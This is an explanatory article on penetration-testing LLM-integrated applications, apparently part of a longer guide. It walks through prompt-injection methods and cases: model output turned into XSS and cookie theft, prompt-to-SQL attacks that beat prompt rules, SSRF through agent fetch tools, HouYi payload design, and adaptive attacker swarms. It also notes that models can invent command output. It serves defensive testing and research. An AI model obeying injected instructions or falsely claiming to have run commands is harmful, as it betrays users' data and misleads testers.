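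A tester who has the source code can find some of these positions without sending any prompts. GitHub's *System prompt injection* describes a rule for the company's code scanner, CodeQL, that flags JavaScript programs for putting user input into a system prompt or a tool description. Scanners have long traced input into database queries in the same way. GitHub advises programmers to put such input in a user message or to accept only values from a fixed list, which was also the defence Lilli's field names needed.

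Test inputs can also be stored in an assistant's saved memory. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how an attacker could reach this memory through cross-site request forgery, an old web flaw in which a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request to another site. The forged request saves the attacker's text in the assistant's memory, and the application may load it into a later prompt. The tester can check the first half of this attack with ordinary methods, by seeing whether the memory endpoint accepts a request from another site.

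### Sending prompts with Burp

Burp Intruder can mark most of the positions in a chat request. PortSwigger lists JSON values among the places where Intruder sets markers automatically, so a tester can cover the role and text of each past message without writing code. The tester still has to supply suitable payloads. Promptfoo's *Finding LLM Jailbreaks with Burp Suite* explains how to generate test prompts with Promptfoo and export them to a file that Intruder can load.

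The export has two settings that are easy to get wrong. In JSON, a quotation mark ends a piece of text, so a prompt that contains one will break the request unless the tester escapes it by putting a backslash in front, which Promptfoo has an option to do. Promptfoo also encodes the file so that prompts can run over several lines, and the tester must set Intruder to decode them. Otherwise, the model receives a string full of percent signs and will probably not do what the prompt asked, which could look like successful resistance in the results table. Walton (2026) similarly warns in *LLMHaxor Update* that a tester with badly formatted messages may not be testing the layer they intended.

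PortSwigger's *AI Prompt Fuzzer* describes Mohamed Idris's add-on for Burp, which works much like Intruder. It uses a placeholder instead of marker characters and can escape special characters in the prompts. The add-on highlights replies that contain a chosen keyword, and the tester can send any of them to Burp's replay tool. Since version 3.0.0, it can also use Burp's AI to write the prompts and select what to try next.

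Walton used the LLMHaxor add-on for the Prompt Golf experiment. It takes each payload from Intruder, has a model on the tester's computer rewrite it, and returns the result to Intruder to send. Testers can also configure it to give the model the target's last reply and the earlier attempts, so the model can adapt. Even in this small experiment, Walton had to add a separate step to escape the model's output for JSON. Walton still finds the tool useful in 2026, despite much better alternatives, because some clients require testers to work on a locked-down machine without internet access, and LLMHaxor runs there without special permissions.

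WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time, are a bigger obstacle. Many chatbots stream their replies over them, a format Intruder handles badly. Three of the 17 plugins in the study used WebSockets, and Walton reports that they have become increasingly standard since the first version of LLMHaxor. The 2026 version includes a small proxy that collects the pieces of each reply and passes them to Intruder as one ordinary response. The tester may still have to copy login details across by hand, obtain access tokens and notice when they expire.

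Conversation state can also distort the results. If the browser holds the history, each copy of the base request contains the same conversation, so every payload starts from the same point. If the server holds it, 50 payloads sent with one conversation identifier become 50 consecutive messages in one chat, and the model's refusal of the third may influence its answer to the fourth. The tester then has to start a new conversation for each payload. Moving the history to the server is the right fix for forged messages, but it makes the application slower to test.

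## Quarkslab's path to an administrator account: web flaws reached through model output

The security company Quarkslab gained an administrator's account by following the output of a chatbot's model, whereas Kaya and colleagues changed the input. Norak (2026), the company's report on the work, describes a red team exercise, a simulated attack that a customer orders on its own systems, against a live service. To protect the customer, the report demonstrates the flaws on a replica, a fictional medical assistant with a login, patient records and a chat window. The replica runs a custom model because the one the team attacked is no longer available.

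### From a chat reply to the administrator's session

The team started with an ordinary user account. They ran a ready-made set of prompts from Spikee, a tool that generates test prompts, sends them and analyses the replies. This was easy because the service did not limit the number of prompts. One test prompt asked for an image, and the chat page displayed it.

A browser fetches an image by sending a request to the image's address. An attacker could therefore have the model write a summary of a patient's data into the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the patient's browser would send the data there when it tried to load the image. But the patient would first have to enter the attacker's prompt in their own chat, so the team kept looking for an attack with more impact.

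Next, they asked the model a harmless health question and told it to end its answer with HTML, the language of web pages, that contained a script. The page inserted the reply without neutralizing the HTML, so the browser ran the script. This is cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker runs a script in a page on someone else's site. Norak blames the lack of a proper Content Security Policy, a list the site sends of scripts and other content the browser may load. The application had also failed to check the reply.

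So far, the testers had only attacked their own browser, but two ordinary web flaws made the script dangerous to other people. The cookie that identified a logged-in user lacked the HttpOnly setting, which stops scripts from reading a cookie, so the script could copy the cookie and send it elsewhere. The application also gave each conversation a predictable web address, and the server returned the conversation to any logged-in user who requested it. This flaw, an insecure direct object reference like the one CodeWall reported in Lilli, let anyone share a conversation by sending its address, even though the page had no "share" button.

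An attacker could now get the model to write the script into the attacker's own conversation, then send an administrator a link to that conversation. When the administrator opened the link, the script would run in their browser and send their cookie to the attacker. The server would then treat any request the attacker sent with that cookie as the administrator's.

The attack depended on the model only at the first step, and the model had to produce the requested output only once. The application saved the reply, so everyone who opened the link received the same text. Norak doesn't report how many attempts the team needed, but the number makes little difference to the severity when prompts are unlimited.

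Norak mainly recommends treating the model as untrusted and validating and encoding every reply. The other recommendations are a strict Content Security Policy and a check on who may open a conversation. Norak doesn't mention the HttpOnly setting, which would have prevented the cookie theft, although the script could still have sent requests as the administrator while the page was open. Norak also doesn't say which repairs the customer made. Quarkslab sells this kind of audit and its screenshots show only the replica, so outsiders can't check the production findings. However, every flaw in the chain is familiar and plausible.

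### Improper output handling

OWASP calls the weakness in the chat page improper output handling. The application passes the model's text unchecked to another program, which treats it as safe. A sink is an operation that does harm if an attacker controls its input. Examples include displaying HTML in a browser, running a database query, passing a command to the operating system's shell and fetching a web address from inside a company's network. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* argues that in these cases the model usually gives an attacker a new way to reach a vulnerable component, rather than creating the vulnerability.

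JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* distinguishes "isolated" prompt injection, where the model has no link to anything that can act, from "integrated" injection, where its output leads to commands or decisions. A tester can easily mistake Quarkslab's case for an isolated one because the replies went only to a chat window, but the chat window was the sink. Even a text terminal can be a sink. PentesterLab (2026) lists a case in which hidden instructions in a spreadsheet made an AI command-line tool print a specially crafted terminal control sequence, without the model executing any command.

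### Cross-site scripting

In ordinary XSS, the tester submits a script and the site displays it. A model can change the text before it is displayed. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* describes a finding in the chat service of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, where the attacker's prompt contained an encoded script and a request to decode it. The model wrote out the readable script, and the page ran it with access to the user's login token. A filter that searched incoming messages for HTML would not have detected the encoded script.

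The classical defence works however the script got into the reply, because the application applies it after the model has written its output. The application encodes the reply, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with harmless equivalents, so the browser displays the script as text. Chat replies often need some formatting, so the application can instead allow a short list of safe elements and remove everything else.

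### SQL injection

In the shop's category search, the programmer wrote the query and the visitor supplied one value, but in some chatbots the model writes the whole query. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023) studied this design in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, using LangChain, a popular library for building language model applications. LangChain gave the model the database's layout and the visitor's question, ran whatever query the model wrote, and then had the model turn the results into an answer.

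Parameterized queries offer little protection here, because the model writes the query's structure. The attacker doesn't need to know SQL. With LangChain's default prompt, a plain English request for everything in the users table was enough.

The researchers built a small job marketplace around GPT-3.5 and gave its chatbot full rights to the database. They tried each of seven attacks 30 times on a chatbot that could run one query per question and, where possible, on another that could run several. The three attacks on the default prompt always worked. The researchers then added rules to the prompt forbidding changes to the data and access to other users' records. A blunt request to ignore the rules failed, but a more elaborate one worked every time. To read another user's data, the attacker only had to claim to be that user.

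The last two attacks used job postings. The first made the chatbot tell other visitors that there were no jobs. It always worked on the single-query chatbot and 60% of the time on the other. The second, which needed several queries, made the chatbot change a victim's email address in the database and then answer the visitor's question as usual. An attacker could use the new address to take over the victim's account.

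The same attacks worked on most of the six other models the researchers tried, except where a model was too unreliable to run the chatbot. GPT-4 resisted the email attack in 2023, but the later, published version of the study, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* by Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, reports that the attack succeeded. For that version, the researchers also examined five open-source applications, which they installed on their own machines. They hired two security analysts and gave each up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. A small model that the researchers had trained to write attack prompts succeeded in 11, with up to 40 tries at each.

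These figures describe models from 2023. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* reports that similar techniques failed on newer models in 2026, although the researchers did not try to improve the prompts. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare. They also list several documented vulnerabilities of this kind in popular frameworks, so the problem extends beyond laboratory chatbots.

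Database permissions still work well. If the chatbot's database account is read-only, the database will refuse a command from the model to delete a table. One of the five applications rejected such commands in its own code, and the researchers' write attacks did not apply to it. Permissions on whole tables can't stop a user from reading someone else's row, so the researchers also wrote a program that rewrites each query before it runs to limit it to the current user's records. The program added less than two milliseconds on average.

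Neither defence stops the false answer about jobs, because the query that produces it is legitimate. The researchers used a second model to look for suspicious text in the query results, but they consider this only a partial solution.

### Server-side request forgery

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker gets a server to send a request somewhere the attacker can't reach directly, such as an administration page that accepts connections only from the same machine. PortSwigger compares attacks on language model integrations to SSRF because in both cases the attacker uses one system to reach another behind it.

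*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* tested the flaw on TicketOracle, a concert ticket assistant that the researchers built for the test. The model had one tool, which could fetch any web address. An administration service on the same machine could list and delete users, and it required no password. The researchers supplied the service's internal address in a chat message. In the "blind" test, the service deleted the user but returned an empty response. The table, from April 2026, shows the number of successes in ten attempts.

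| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Delete data | Delete data, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was equally vulnerable in every row, so a tester who tried only GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6 could have wrongly concluded that it was safe. The scores are less precise than they look, because the researchers made all ten attempts in a single conversation, where earlier replies may have influenced later ones. Claude's refusals became shorter and firmer as the conversation went on.

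The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt, which blocked every direct attack on every model. A planted review that claimed the list had been extended worked on Llama in all ten attempts, up from six before the list was added. On GPT-oss, the same review went from five successes to none. The list was only text in a prompt, so enforcing it depended on the model.

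The classical defence is to put the list in the application's code. The model supplies an event number, and the application builds the address. Network rules can also block the server from contacting internal addresses, and the administration service should require a login even for requests from its own machine. PortSwigger's general advice is to treat every API the model can reach as publicly accessible.

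### Telling real execution from invented output

If a tester asks a chatbot to run a command, the model may make up a convincing result without running anything. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* when looking for remote code execution (RCE), in which an attacker runs their own code on someone else's server. Many frameworks made RCE possible by having the model write a program to answer a question, for example about a spreadsheet, and then running it.

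Their tool, LLMSmith, traced calls backwards from the Python functions that execute code to the functions that application developers use. The researchers found 20 vulnerabilities across 11 frameworks, and 19 of them allowed remote code execution. Thirteen received an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use a vulnerable framework, and their attacks succeeded against 17. Sixteen allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications whose source code was public, but only 3 of the 27 others. Because the researchers picked likely targets, the success rate of one in three doesn't apply to language model applications in general. It may also be too low for the targets they picked, because 13 of the 34 failures were applications that didn't work properly.

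To find out whether an application actually ran code, the researchers asked it to hash a random string, decode some encoded text and do a complicated calculation. A hash is a long, scrambled-looking number computed from a text, which a model is very unlikely to guess. Twenty applications got at least two of the three problems right. A current model may do the calculation and the decoding without running code, so the hash is now probably the most useful test. But even a correct hash doesn't show where the code ran, and two of the applications ran it in the visitor's browser, where it couldn't harm the server.

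*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 CVE identifiers from a later tool that looks for paths from prompts to dangerous operations in AI agents. *TaintP2X* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such paths across 75 open-source projects. Developers have confirmed seven of the vulnerabilities and fixed five.

### Callbacks and other yes-or-no signs

Web testers can detect flaws that leave no trace in the response by having the target contact a server the testers control. They put the server's address in each payload with a different random label. The server records the label, the time and the sender's address, so the tester can tell which payload caused the contact. This is called an out-of-band callback because the evidence doesn't travel in the application's reply. Burp's professional edition includes a service for this, Collaborator.

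LLMSmith tested language model applications with a callback. After confirming that an application could run simple commands, the researchers had it run one that contacted their own server, and 16 of the 51 applications did so. The server's log is better evidence of contact than the model's output, because a model can write that it contacted a server without having done so.

In TicketOracle's blind test, the researchers confirmed each deletion in a log on the application's own server, which an outside tester usually can't read. Qwen3 Coder sent the forbidden request in seven of ten attempts. A single log entry is enough to prove that the path exists, and the three failures don't cast doubt on the seven entries. The success rate affects how many attempts an attacker would need and how many a tester should make before giving up.

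The same goes for a script that runs or a query that executes. The tester can check the effect without interpreting the model's reply, which may wrongly suggest success or failure. In the 2023 SQL study, two models changed the victim's email address in the database, but the attacks looked like failures because the models then either revealed the attack in their answer or got stuck repeating the update. TicketOracle may have undercounted successful attacks for a similar reason. Outside the blind test, it counted an attack as successful only if the model also repeated the result to the user, so a deletion that the reply didn't mention would have counted as a failure.

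A callback shows that something contacted the tester's server, but not what. The tester can usually tell from the sender's address whether the request came from the victim's browser, as it would with Quarkslab's image, or from the application's server, as in SSRF. Some chatbots are supposed to open public web pages, so a callback from one of them may be normal behaviour. The tester would then also need to show that the chatbot can reach an internal address.

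A missing callback is much weaker evidence, because the model may have refused on that attempt or copied the label incorrectly, or a firewall may have blocked the connection after the command ran.

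## HouYi: borrowing the payload from SQL injection

Quarkslab's testers started with a ready-made set of prompts, much as a web tester starts with a wordlist. The strings in a SQL injection wordlist share a design that has worked for nearly thirty years. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, tried to apply that design to prompts. (They are not the Liu and Deng who built LLMSmith.) They called their tool HouYi, after an archer in Chinese mythology.

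### Ending the context

If an attacker types a command into the shop's category search, the database treats it as a category name because the query puts the input between quotation marks. The payload therefore includes a quotation mark, which ends the category name early. The database reads whatever follows as part of the query, such as an extra condition that is true for every product. The query's original closing quotation mark is now left over and would cause an error, so the payload usually ends with a comment marker, which makes the database ignore the rest of the line.

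Liu and colleagues came to think that prompt injections often failed because they skipped the first step. In a pilot study, they tested ten commercial applications, two from each of five categories such as chatbots and writing assistants. They used three kinds of prompt injection known at the time and repeated every attack five times. In each attack, they tried to make the application output a fixed phrase, answer an easy question or reveal its own prompt.

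Requests for the prompt failed on all ten applications. The two chatbots answered the easy question every time, but the researchers largely discounted this because chatbots are meant to answer questions. One code assistant produced the fixed phrase in four of five attempts, but only inside web page code, which it was built to write. The paper's text counts two partial successes, although its table marks three applications.

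One attack failed because a decision assistant treated the injected command as a decision the user was considering and listed its pros and cons. The command remained data for the model to analyse, like text inside quotation marks in an SQL query. Other attacks failed because the application accepted or displayed only text in a certain format, or timed out when the model took too long.

HouYi therefore builds each payload from three parts. The framework component is an ordinary request that the application expects, which keeps the application working normally. The separator component serves the same purpose as the quotation mark in SQL injection: it makes the model treat the preceding text as finished and what follows as a new instruction. The disruptor component is the attacker's actual request. HouYi uses a model to infer the application's purpose from its documentation and some normal exchanges,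 then writes the first two parts to suit. If an attempt fails, HouYi tries different versions of those two parts, a simple form of the feedback-guided mutation found in newer fuzzers.

### The 2023 results

The main test covered 36 applications, including the ten from the pilot. Liu and colleagues tried to make each one reveal its prompt, write unrelated code, add the attacker's words to its output, write spam and ask users for personal information. They made five attempts at each goal and checked the results by hand. At least one attempt worked on 31 of the 36 applications (86%), including eight of the ten from the pilot. Three of the other five used models specialized for a single task.

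Ten vendors confirmed the findings, and three of them, Notion, Parea and Writesonic, allowed the researchers to name them. Writesonic's developers confirmed that the prompt HouYi extracted was theirs, which is useful evidence because a model can invent a plausible prompt.

The 86% figure is probably too high, because several of the 31 applications were chatbots, which may be meant to write code on request. The researchers had raised the same objection to their own pilot results. The figure is also dated, since the applications ran on models from 2023 or earlier, and the researchers warned that the attacks might stop working as models and defences changed.

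In a more direct test of the borrowed idea, the researchers ran HouYi with only one kind of separator at a time. Separators helped, but the kind closest to SQL's quotation mark, which used line breaks and other special characters, found the fewest vulnerable applications. Some applications probably removed the characters, and in others the model ignored them and treated the rest as more user data. Separators that worked through meaning, by bringing the previous task to a natural close, found the most.

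### Where the analogy breaks

Prompt injection has the same underlying cause as SQL injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls prompt injection the newest case of an old failure, in which control and data share a channel with no structural boundary between them.

The comparison with SQL injection fails because databases and models process input differently. SQL's grammar gives a quoted value a definite end, which the database finds in the same place every time. A model processes the whole prompt as one text, so no characters can mark a definite end to a product review inside it. A separator can only make the model more likely to interpret the prompt as the attacker intends.

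As a result, a tester learns much less from a failed prompt injection than from a failed SQL injection. An unmatched quotation mark can produce a database error even when the attack fails, and CodeWall's agent needed only fifteen rounds of such errors to work out Lilli's query. A failed prompt injection often produces only an ordinary reply. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, warns that a tester used to SQL injection might see one failure and conclude that the application is safe, when the same payload would work on a later try.

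The two attacks also differ in how they can be fixed. David C worries that developers who think of prompt injection as another kind of SQL injection will expect a fix as complete as the parameterized query. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark which parts of the prompt are data, but these methods add a distinction between instructions and data to a system that has none of its own. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

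The post suggests a different comparison, with a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit the damage instead. For example, the post recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the shop's chatbot would lose access to the customer's orders after reading a stranger's review. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C says, the application may be a poor use for a language model.

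Simon Willison (2025) objects to partial defences on similar grounds. He argues that parameterized queries, used correctly, protect completely against SQL injection, and that a programmer who makes a mistake with them can correct it and be fully protected again. He is replying to people who often tell him that a defence that works 99% of the time is still worthwhile because no security fix is perfect.

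Researchers have tried to build a counterpart to the parameterized query for language models. One defence, StruQ (from "structured queries"), trains a model to follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore any in the part reserved for data. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past StruQ in every case they tested.

Two replies defend part of the analogy. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) accepts that it is a poor guide to mitigation but finds it useful for giving attackers, defenders and analysts a common way to describe the parts of an attack. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) offers a more optimistic view of mitigation and expects prompt injection to need an architectural fix like SQL's, perhaps with separate channels for instructions and data. It adds that web applications still had problems with logins and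 access control after developers adopted parameterized queries. Even with a perfect fix for prompt injection, the shop would still need to control who may see order 1042.

HouYi's results support the more modest of these replies. The analogy helped Liu and colleagues design payloads but did not lead them to a fix. They tested six defences that developers were using in 2023, including some that put markers around the user's text, and report that HouYi could bypass them.

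### What public payloads have in common

A SQL injection wordlist stays useful for a long time because the grammar it exploits hardly changes. Prompt injection has no such grammar to exploit, so the usefulness of a prompt injection list depends on whether the attacks share some other structure.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack texts and developed a classification called PIAtlas. It sorts attacks by which part of the injected text the attacker manipulates to make the model comply. Its six classes contain 34 techniques and cover the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason given for complying, the situation described and the form required for the reply. A language model labelled 8,663 of the texts, and its labels closely matched the first author's on a sample of 300.

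The median template among the 4,663 labelled ones from benchmarks combines two classes and three techniques, and 77% of them use only one or two classes. Published payloads therefore break down into a few recurring parts, as HouYi's design suggested, although the parts differ from HouYi's. Damianakis and Psounis count HouYi among the earlier schemes that name only some of the classes.

The length of a list is therefore a poor measure of how much it tests. The ASB benchmark contributed 2,000 templates that use only two of the six classes, while 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues, who described indirect injection in 2023, cover all six. A tester who loaded the ASB templates into Intruder would send a hundred times as many requests as one who loaded the Greshake templates, but would try a third as many kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis recommend measuring coverage by the classes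 tried, though they have not yet tested whether a search guided by their classes finds more flaws.

They also found that people attacking a live defence write different payloads from the ones in benchmarks. Their evidence comes from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which contestants attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts. Contestants disguised the text in 69% of the sampled templates, compared with 5% in the benchmarks, and faked its source in 76%, compared with 35%. This is only one competition, and the sample shows what contestants tried, not necessarily what worked. Across LLMail-Inject and another competition, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal, so a tester who downloads the full record of such a contest will get mostly failed attacks.

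### Attacks that move between models

Testers who use a public list of attacks rely on attacks that worked on one model to work on others. The best evidence on this comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The success rate ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL.

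How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A short list of attacks that beat resistant models may therefore be more useful than a long list of attacks on weaker ones. However, 44 attacks is a small sample, and contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another during the competition, which may have made attacks look more transferable than they are.

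These lists also go out of date quickly. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that the fixed payloads in early benchmarks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attacks from the Gray Swan competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

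That does not make those models safe. Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from 16 cooperating AI agents that revise their payloads based on the results. They gave it 100 scenarios and up to 320 attempts at each. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, it succeeded in 34 scenarios, 13 of them within the first 150 attempts. Against each of three open-weight models, it succeeded in 99. The researchers had switched off the extra defences that normally surround Gemini, so the results are a better measure of the models than of finished products. The attacker's goals were also harmless, unrelated tool calls, which a model may be less likely to refuse than dangerous ones.

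### Fixed lists and defences

A fixed list of attacks is especially misleading as a test of a defence. Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one defence, the success rate rose from 2% on a standard benchmark to 96% with adapted attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with success rates of up to 50% against defences that had looked strong on fixed attacks.

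David C warns developers not to rely on filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. A tester's list of payloads has the same weakness. If the list and the filter come from the same public sources, the filter may block every payload on the list and still miss the next attacker's wording.

Checks in ordinary code can withstand attacks much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is encouraging for applications whose developers know exactly which secret to protect, but a false statement about the shop's stock would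 be much harder to filter.

### Uses for an old list

Trying a fixed list of payloads is still a low-effort first step, and any payload that works counts as a finding, even an old one. Quarkslab used ready-made prompts to discover that the chat page would display images. This behavior came from the page's code, and finding it required no special skill in persuading the model. Old browser and database payloads also remain useful when a model's output contains them, because the browser or database that receives the output still parses it as HTML or SQL.

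A list can also give an adaptive attacker a starting point. Kurakin and colleagues compared attackers with no stored strategies, attackers with a collection prepared on an older Gemini model, and attackers with a collection that began empty and grew with each success. All of them targeted Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 attempts.

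| Attacking model | No stored strategies | Prepared collection | Collection built during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The prepared collection tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but made almost no difference to the stronger attacker's. Both did best with strategies they had just discovered on the target. Web testers also work this way when they find an odd response and write the next payload by hand.

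## OpenAI's 50% rule: what replaying a request proves

A tester who finds a working payload still has to convince the application's owner. In a bug bounty, a program that pays outside researchers for reporting flaws, the company usually tries the attack before it pays. On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse of its AI products. One kind of report covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, such as ChatGPT Agent, and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's data. For these reports, the behaviour "must be reproducible at least 50% of the time."

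The announcement sets no percentage for the other categories, such as a model revealing proprietary information about its reasoning. Flaws that let users exceed their permissions belong in OpenAI's separate Security Bug Bounty. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules, are out of scope. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* adds that issues must be consistently reproducible and that any victim accounts must be test accounts the researcher owns.

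OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts the 50% refers to. One success in two attempts would meet the rule as written, and so would 50 in 100, which is far better evidence.

Ordinary web findings rarely need a reproduction rate. In the shop's category search, the request with the extra quotation mark returned the database error every time, so one exact replay would confirm the finding. Race conditions are one exception, because they appear only when two requests arrive at almost the same moment. A tester may need hundreds of tries to trigger one, but can usually explain the failures and improve the odds by adjusting the timing.

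According to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026), many conventional bug bounty programs already require an exploit to work at least half the time. A typical SQL injection easily meets this requirement because it works on every attempt. The requirement is much harder to meet for an attack that depends on a model's reply.

Microsoft's bounty for the Copilot assistant requires a flaw to be "reproducible on the latest, fully patched version of the product or service," but sets no success rate. A researcher whose hijack worked in three of ten attempts on the current version would fail OpenAI's test but could argue that they had passed Microsoft's.

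### Why replays differ

Replaying a request in Burp sends the same bytes to the server, but those bytes are only part of the model's input, and the model's reply is partly random.

Sampling is the most familiar reason the same request can produce different results. In 2024, Selvi sent a small test application a payload meant to make it always answer "Secure". It answered "Insecure", but the attack worked when Selvi repeated the same input. Selvi gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows only that a single failure can mislead. Selvi advises testers to send each payload, or slight variations of it, several times and then verify any success. Clients and testers should also agree in advance on how many connections the testers may use and how the model is configured, because a tight limit or a highly variable model slows thorough testing.

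Conversation state can change the prompt itself, because a server that stores the chat adds each replay to the same conversation.

Retrieved content changes too. The shop's chatbot might include a planted review in the prompt on Monday and leave it out on Tuesday because staff have added a help page that matches the question better. An agent that reads live websites or a mailbox will run into such changes more often.

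Model providers can also update a model without telling the companies that use it. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) illustrates this with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, recommends that those companies freeze non-critical updates while a bounty is open and announce emergency patches promptly so that researchers don't test "moving targets".

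A replay may even reach a different model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a classifier screens requests and can redirect them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Two replays with slightly different conversation histories could therefore get answers from different models.

### A thousand identical requests

Replies can differ even if the tester can set the temperature to zero. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines measured how much. For the main experiment in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero, and each reply ran to 1,000 tokens.

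The 1,000 replies came in 80 versions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Response diffing on the exact text would have flagged a difference in more than 92% of randomly chosen pairs of replies. Rare variants are also easy to miss. A tester who replayed the request 20 times would have had about a 15% chance of seeing "New York City" at least once.

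The differences begin with rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, if a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then adds −10²⁰, the 0.1 is lost in rounding and the total is 0, but if it adds the two large numbers first, the total is 0.1.

Thinking Machines traced the variation to batching. A server processes several users' requests together to save time, and the software divides up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch, which depends on how busy the service is. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips that run these models. The chips do many calculations at once, and the usual explanation was that they added up the results in whatever order the calculations finished. But when Thinking Machines repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was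 identical every time.

Other people's traffic can therefore change the last digits of the model's calculations for a tester's request. This usually doesn't affect the response, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs. The model then generates every later token from different text.

To fix this, the company rewrote the relevant calculations so that the additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The repaired software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repaired versions.

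Only the operator of a model can apply this fix. A tester could ask a client that hosts its own model to turn it on during the test, but could not ask the same of a commercial provider with thousands of other customers. The fix also doesn't prevent responses from varying when the conversation, the retrieved passages or the model changes. Exact repeatability helps a tester study one request, but a payload might fail identically 1,000 times while a version with one word changed works every time, so the tester still has to vary the wording to learn about similar requests.

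### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

When replies vary, a tester can estimate each payload's success rate from repeated attempts. The textbook formulas for this assume that the rate stays the same and that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others.

Call the chance that one attempt succeeds p. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

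`1 − (1 − p)^n`

A payload that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts. The table shows the chance of at least one success for other rates.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same formula shows how little a short run of failures proves. Statisticians usually rule out a success rate if it would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. A single failure, such as Selvi's first reply, therefore rules out only rates above 95%. After 20 failures in a row, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, and after 60, about 5%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly these limits.

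Five successes in ten attempts also leave a wide range for the true success rate, from about 24% to 76% by the Wilson interval, a standard method that Bhardwaj recommends for small samples. The more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 19% to 81%. With 50 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

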